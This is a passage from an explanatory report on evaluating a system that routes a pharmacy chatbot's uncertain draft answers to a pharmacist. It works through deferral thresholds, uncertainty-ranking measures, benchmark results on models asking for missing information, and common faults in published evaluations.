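Experts' corrections did not always fix errors. In 66% of corrections to medical answers, experts added information the chatbot lacked, and medical corrections often reflected an individual expert's preferences. A router that counted every correction as a mistake would learn to defer good drafts whenever a particular pharmacist preferred different wording. About 9% of corrections contained a clarifying question, often because a translation or transcription was unclear, so experts spent some of their time on problems the system could have asked the patient about.

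*CataractBot* (2024), a study of a chatbot for cataract patients, suggests reducing the workload by sending an answer without another check if an expert has repeatedly marked it as correct for that specific question. This would suit routine questions about storing a drug, as long as these answers stay in the random sample that pharmacists grade.

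## Measuring whether the system works

A deferral system can work badly because its signal ranks answers poorly, its threshold is set too high or too low, or the pharmacist's replies are no better than the drafts they replace. Each fault needs a different fix, so the pharmacy should test for each separately.

### Five graded answers

Suppose the model drafts answers to five questions. From most to least confident, the drafts earn grades of 1.0, 0.9, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.2. As before, a deferred question is worth 0.75, which is the pharmacist's average grade of 0.85 minus the deferral cost of 0.10. The router defers the least confident drafts first:

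| Questions deferred | Mean grade of the drafts sent | Value of the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 5 | none sent | 0.75 |

With three questions deferred, for example, the system is worth (1.0 + 0.9 + 3 × 0.75) / 5 = 0.83. Deferring a fourth raises the mean grade of the drafts sent to its highest level, but lowers the value of the system because it replaces a draft worth 0.9 with a reply worth 0.75. A pharmacy that set its threshold by looking only at the drafts it sends would defer too much.

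The signal ranks one pair of drafts incorrectly, putting the draft worth 0.4 above the one worth 0.8. With a perfect ranking, the best policy would be to defer the two worst drafts, and the system would be worth 0.84. The ranking mistake lowers this by only 0.01, to 0.83. If the pharmacy's threshold defers just one question, the value drops to 0.77, a further loss of 0.06. This pharmacy should adjust its threshold before it looks for a better signal.

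Even with the poor threshold, the system scores higher than the model alone (0.66) and slightly higher than the pharmacist alone (0.75). The second comparison depends on the deferral cost. Without it, the pharmacist alone scores 0.85 and the system with one deferral scores 0.79. The doctors get worse answers than she would have given them, and the system comes out ahead only because it saves her time. With three deferrals, it scores 0.89 without the deferral cost, so its answers are also better than hers. The pharmacy should report scores with and without the deferral cost, since the doctors may not care about saving her time.

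All this assumes that the pharmacist is equally good at every question. Suppose her replies, after the deferral cost, are worth 0.90 on the two questions the model is most confident about and 0.65 on the other three. Her average is still 0.75, but the system with three deferrals is now worth (1.0 + 0.9 + 3 × 0.65) / 5 = 0.77. Its advantage over her shrinks from 0.08 to 0.02, which a test that uses only her average grade would not show.

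### Measures of ranking

AUC is the chance that a signal ranks a right answer above a wrong one, so every answer must count as either right or wrong. For graded answers, someone has to choose a pass mark. With a pass mark of 0.7, three of the five drafts pass and two fail, which gives six pairs of passing and failing drafts. The signal ranks five of these pairs correctly, so the AUC is 5/6. With a pass mark of 0.85, only the two most confident drafts pass, and the AUC is 1.

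An accuracy–rejection curve shows how accurate the remaining answers are as the system rejects more of them. For graded answers, the mean grade replaces accuracy, as in the middle column of the table above. The area under the curve is its average height, which is 0.83 over the five rows with a value. A risk–coverage curve presents the same information as the average loss of the answers kept, or 1 minus their mean grade, against the share kept. In the table, the risk at 40% coverage is 0.05. The area under this curve is 0.17, and lower is better.

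Both areas depend on the quality of the model as well as the signal. A model whose answers average 0.90 would have an area of about 0.90 under the first curve with a useless signal, which is more than the five drafts would get with a perfect one. The prediction–rejection ratio corrects for this by comparing the signal with two baselines:

(area for the signal − area for random rejection) / (area for ideal rejection − area for random rejection).

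Random rejection leaves the mean grade at 0.66 on average, however many drafts the system rejects. Ideal rejection always removes the worst draft first, which gives an area of 0.857. The ratio is therefore (0.830 − 0.66) / (0.857 − 0.66) = 0.86. A signal worse than random has a negative ratio.

Researchers compute this ratio over different ranges of rejection rates. *Evolutionary Search for Automated Design of Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (Seleznyov, Korbut and colleagues, 2026) stops at 50%, because higher rates are usually impractical. In the example, that leaves only the rows with zero, one and two deferrals, and the ratio falls to 0.62 because the one ranking mistake now has more weight. Ratios from different papers are comparable only if they cover the same range.

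Rank calibration tests whether average quality falls steadily as the signal gets worse. A program sorts the answers by the signal, divides them into groups of equal size, and calculates each group's average grade. It then ranks the groups by signal and by average grade. The error is the average difference between a group's two ranks, divided by the number of groups. If each of the five drafts is its own group, two of them differ by one rank, so the error is (2/5) / 5 = 0.08. With ten groups, the error is about 0.33 for a random order and 0.5 for a reversed one.

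Of these measures, only AUC needs a pass mark. None of them can show whether the threshold is right, because they depend only on the order of the answers. If a fault in the program lowered every predicted grade by 0.2, these measures would all stay the same, but the router would defer far more questions. To check the threshold, the pharmacy has to compare predicted grades with actual ones and calculate the system's value at the threshold it plans to use.

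### Comparing 46 signals on several measures

In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of measure affects which signals look best. They computed 46 signals for three small open models from 2023 on four tasks. The models had to answer from supplied documents without adding anything, answer short factual questions, write long factual answers, and refuse questions about things that don't exist. Human annotators marked the errors in the first task, and a judge model graded the other three. They didn't hand any questions over to an expert.

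For each of the 12 combinations of model and task, the researchers ranked the signals by each measure and compared the rankings. The rankings by AUC and by prediction–rejection ratio had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. Rank calibration agreed less closely with the other two measures; its correlations were 0.72 to 0.96 with AUC and 0.60 to 0.94 with the prediction–rejection ratio.

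The lowest of these came from Llama 2 7B on short factual questions. In that test, the probability of the whole answer had a prediction–rejection ratio of 0.35, compared with 0.17 for perplexity. But perplexity had a slightly better rank-calibration error, 0.12 against 0.14. The uncertainty in each error was about 0.03, so some of the disagreement between the measures may be noise.

The task had a much larger effect on the order. These are the AUCs of five signals, averaged over the three models:

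| Signal | Using documents | Short facts | Long factual answers | Things that don't exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Number of tokens in the answer | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| P(True) | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Average agreement in meaning between samples | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.45 |

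Agreement in meaning was the best of these five at detecting errors in short and long factual answers, but it was worse than chance on the other two tasks. Two signals kept their order only about 55% of the time on average when the task changed and the model stayed the same (chance is 50%), compared with 65% to 85% when the model changed and the task stayed the same. So a pharmacy can choose its signal by AUC or by prediction–rejection ratio without much risk, but it can't rely on a ranking of signals from someone else's task.

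Counting tokens did well because long answers contained errors more often than short ones. When Llama 2 13B worked from documents, 27% of its shortest answers and 85% of its longest contained an error. Among answers of similar length, counting tokens had an AUC of only 0.54 to 0.57. A pharmacy's signal could look good for a similar reason. If the model does badly on transplant questions and well on storage questions, any signal that distinguishes the two topics will have a high AUC, even if it can't tell a good transplant answer from a bad one.

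The long factual answers also show the problem with pass marks. Each answer's grade combined the share of its claims that were supported with the number of supported claims, up to 32. An answer with ten supported claims and no mistakes earned 0.476, so it counted as an error at the pass mark of 0.5. Agnimo and colleagues then varied the pass mark. For Llama 2 13B, answer probability did slightly better than semantic entropy at 0.5 (0.589 compared with 0.577), but much worse at 0.7 (0.566 compared with 0.678). Only 26 of the 1,999 answers reached 0.7, so the reversal depends on very few good answers. The prediction–rejection ratio doesn't use a pass mark, but it would still penalise a pharmacist's short, correct reply if the grade rewards length.

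Replacing the judge had little effect on the ranking of signals. The correlation between the rankings under the two judges was at least 0.906 in all nine comparisons. But the two judges gave the same pass-or-fail grade to only 72% of Mistral 7B's long answers. A judge may therefore be good enough for choosing a signal but not for setting a threshold, which depends on the grades themselves.

The three models got 86% to 93% of the short factual questions wrong, not counting those they declined to answer. They are too inaccurate for a pharmacy to use, and the AUCs could be very different for a current model.

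### Scoring requests for help

A language model that decides for itself to ask a person uses no signal or router, so a test of that ability has to score its requests. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, built such a test from 300 programming and database tasks. Annotators removed or obscured three to five facts that each task depended on. One database task, for example, is to count "quick pit stops", but nothing defines how short a quick stop is. The model can ask questions of a simulated colleague, another language model with a list of the missing facts. The colleague returns the stored answer if a question matches an item on the list, and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant.

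The score, Ask-F1, combines two numbers. Precision is the share of the model's questions that match a missing fact, and recall is the share of missing facts that the model obtains. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a task lacks five facts, and a model obtains four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is about 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. An ordinary average of recall and precision would be 44%, which would reward the model for asking too many questions.

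These are some of the results for the database tasks. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded:

| Model | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69% | 52% | 59% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 61% | 57% | 39% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 65% | 43% | 52% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43% | 63% | 51% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 59% | 44% | 35% |
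| GPT-5.3-Codex | 55% | 14% | 22% | 5% |

When four of the models in the study received all the missing facts in advance, they solved 86% to 91% of these tasks. Most failures therefore came from not obtaining the facts or not using them properly.

GPT-5.5 has the highest Ask-F1 in the table, but four models with lower scores solved more tasks. The number of tasks solved follows recall much more closely than Ask-F1, because a model can't solve a task without every missing fact. Ask-F1 weights precision and recall equally, which would be right only if asking an unnecessary question did about as much harm as failing to ask for a missing fact.

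A pharmacy could score deferrals the same way, but it would run into the same problem. In the five-answer example, the drafts graded 0.4 and 0.2 are worth less than a deferred question. Deferring one question catches one of them, for 100% precision and 50% recall. Deferring four catches both, for 50% precision and 100% recall. The F1 is 67% in both cases, but the system is worth 0.77 in the first and 0.80 in the second. Failing to defer the draft worth 0.4 loses 0.35 on that question, while needlessly deferring the one worth 0.8 loses only 0.05. F1 counts each as one mistake, so the pharmacy should use the value of the system to make its decision, and precision and recall to find out what went wrong.

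Trinh and colleagues also found that a model may have to start work before it can tell what information is missing. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 obtained 61% of the missing facts when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. The pharmacy should therefore test its model with the same access to patient records that it will have once deployed.

The researchers then trained Qwen3 32B to ask better questions. The model earned 0.3 for each question that matched a missing fact, lost 0.1 for each one that didn't, and received a final reward equal to the share of missing facts it had found. If a task lacks four facts, a matching question earns 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, so asking raises the expected reward whenever the chance of a match is above about 15%. Precision, recall and the number of tasks solved all rose on held-out tasks. Training on database tasks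 also improved the model's requests on programming tasks, and vice versa. These results come from test sets of only 30 tasks each.

HiL-Bench covers only part of what a pharmacy needs to test. Its models request missing facts and then finish the work themselves, so it doesn't measure whether they hand over questions they can't answer. Every task is missing information, so the benchmark has no complete requests for which a model should ask nothing. The simulated colleague answers immediately and treats all questions outside its list as irrelevant, even sensible ones. A real pharmacist would sometimes answer such questions, and some of those answers would be wrong.

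### A test for the pharmacy

Suppose the pharmacy has 1,200 past questions. It could split them into three parts, with 600 to train the router, 200 to set the threshold and 400 for the final test. The test should use the most recent questions, because the system will handle future ones. Follow-up questions about the same patient should stay in the same part, or the router may have seen a near copy of a test question during training.

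The threshold should be set on different data from the data used to test the system, because the threshold that scores best on one set of answers does so partly by luck. On the five drafts above, the best choice was to send only the two most confident. Suppose five new drafts, with the same confidence levels as before, are graded 0.9, 0.7, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The old threshold again sends the first two, and the system is worth 0.77. If the pharmacy chose the threshold after seeing the new grades, it would send three drafts and report 0.80, a result it could not expect to match on the next five.

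For every test question, the pharmacy needs the model's draft and a pharmacist's independent reply. Blinded graders, or a judge model whose grades people have checked on both kinds of answer, should grade both. If the live system will show the pharmacist the draft, the test also needs replies that pharmacists wrote after seeing it. Questions the pharmacist received but never answered should stay in the test with a grade of 0.

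The pharmacy can then calculate what the system would have earned, using the draft's grade where the router sends the draft and the pharmacist's grade where it defers. It should compare this with the model alone, the pharmacist alone, and a router that defers the same share of questions at random. Without the deferral cost, the five-answer system earns 0.79 when it defers one question in five. Random deferral at the same rate earns 0.70, so the signal is useful. The shares have to match because random deferral of four in five would earn 0.2 × 0.66 + 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.81 just by having the pharmacist answer most of the questions. If deferred questions take her longer than average, the comparison should match her working time instead.

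Each difference needs an interval, which resampling can easily provide. A program draws 400 questions at random from the 400 test questions, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates the difference between the two systems on this sample and repeats the process 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Both systems must use the same draws, as they did when Agnimo and colleagues compared pairs of signals, because otherwise part of the difference could come from one system getting easier questions.

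Suppose the difference in value between the system and the pharmacist alone has a standard deviation of 0.3 from one question to the next. With 400 questions, the interval extends about 0.03 on each side, so the test could easily miss an advantage of 0.02. Narrowing it to 0.01 on each side would take about 3,500 questions. Results for each type of question are even less certain. If 40 of the 400 concern transplant patients, the interval for them extends about 0.09 on each side. The pharmacy still needs these results, because a good overall average can hide harm to a small group. The pharmacy can include extra transplant questions in the test and give them less weight in the overall average.

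The pharmacy should repeat the test whenever the model changes. Across all the tasks in HiL-Bench, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 both had a precision of 53%, but recall rose from 25% to 53%. A pharmacy that upgraded would have received about the same share of useful requests, but probably many more requests. Models also differ widely in the level of confidence at which they act, so even a better model could send the pharmacist more questions than she can answer. Past questions can't show how a queue will behave, so the pharmacy should run the new system alongside its normal service for a few weeks before it sends any drafts unreviewed.

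### Recognising faults in published results

Readers can usually tell when a paper has simulated a perfect expert, because accuracy reaches 100% when the system defers every question. The assumption is harder to notice when a paper reports accuracy only on the questions the model kept, as *Fail Fast, or Ask* did. Readers can often correct for it themselves. Suppose a model is right on 90% of all questions, and a system defers the 20% on which it is right only 60% of the time, leaving questions on which it is right 97.5% of the time. With a perfect expert, the system's accuracy is 0.8 × 97.5% + 20% = 98%. With an expert who is right on 70% of the deferred questions, the system's accuracy is 92%, and its improvement over the model alone drops from 8 percentage points to 2.

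A judge that makes the same mistakes as the model can hide errors. Suppose 200 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, but the judge accepts 100 of the wrong ones, so the model's error rate appears to be 10%. If the router defers exactly the 100 drafts that the judge rejects, the reported error rate among the remaining 900 falls to zero, although 100 of them, or 11%, are still wrong. This is a concern when one model, or several from the same family, wrote and graded the answers, as in Cohen and colleagues' study of questions to clinicians. Having people grade a sample that includes answers the judge was confident about can reveal these errors.

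If researchers chose the threshold on the test data, the reported error rate often lands exactly on the target, and the paper mentions no separate data for setting the threshold. Such a threshold can easily miss the target on new data. In tests by Jung and colleagues, a threshold that had just met its target on past data met it on new data less than half the time. Choosing the best signal on the test data causes the same problem. Seleznyov and colleagues had language models write programs that compute signals. They used one dataset to shortlist 30 programs by Claude models, then reported those ranked 1st, 8th, 15th, 22nd and 30th on the test data. The top score probably slightly overstates that program's performance, since it is the best of 30, but the other four scores give readers an idea of what to expect.

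Papers sometimes draw conclusions about written answers from multiple-choice tests, which you can usually tell from the dataset names. Results can change greatly when the answers are longer. Seleznyov and colleagues tested the probability of the whole answer as a signal for Llama 3.1 8B. Its prediction–rejection ratio was 0.76 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and 0.90 on school mathematics problems, but 0.33 on summaries of conversations and between 0.32 and 0.44 on four translation tasks. Some of this drop may come from the grading, which scored summaries and translations by the words they shared with a reference. If a pharmacy's written replies behaved like the summaries, the ratio would be far below the 0.76 measured on the multiple-choice test.

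Programs that do well on short right-or-wrong statements may not do well on longer answers either. In the same study, the best programs beat the probability of the answer on six of nine sets of short factual claims. But on the mixture of short and long answers, where quality was often a matter of degree, the Claude-written programs that had ranked first and 30th on the claims averaged 0.543 and 0.545, nearly the same as the probability's 0.544.
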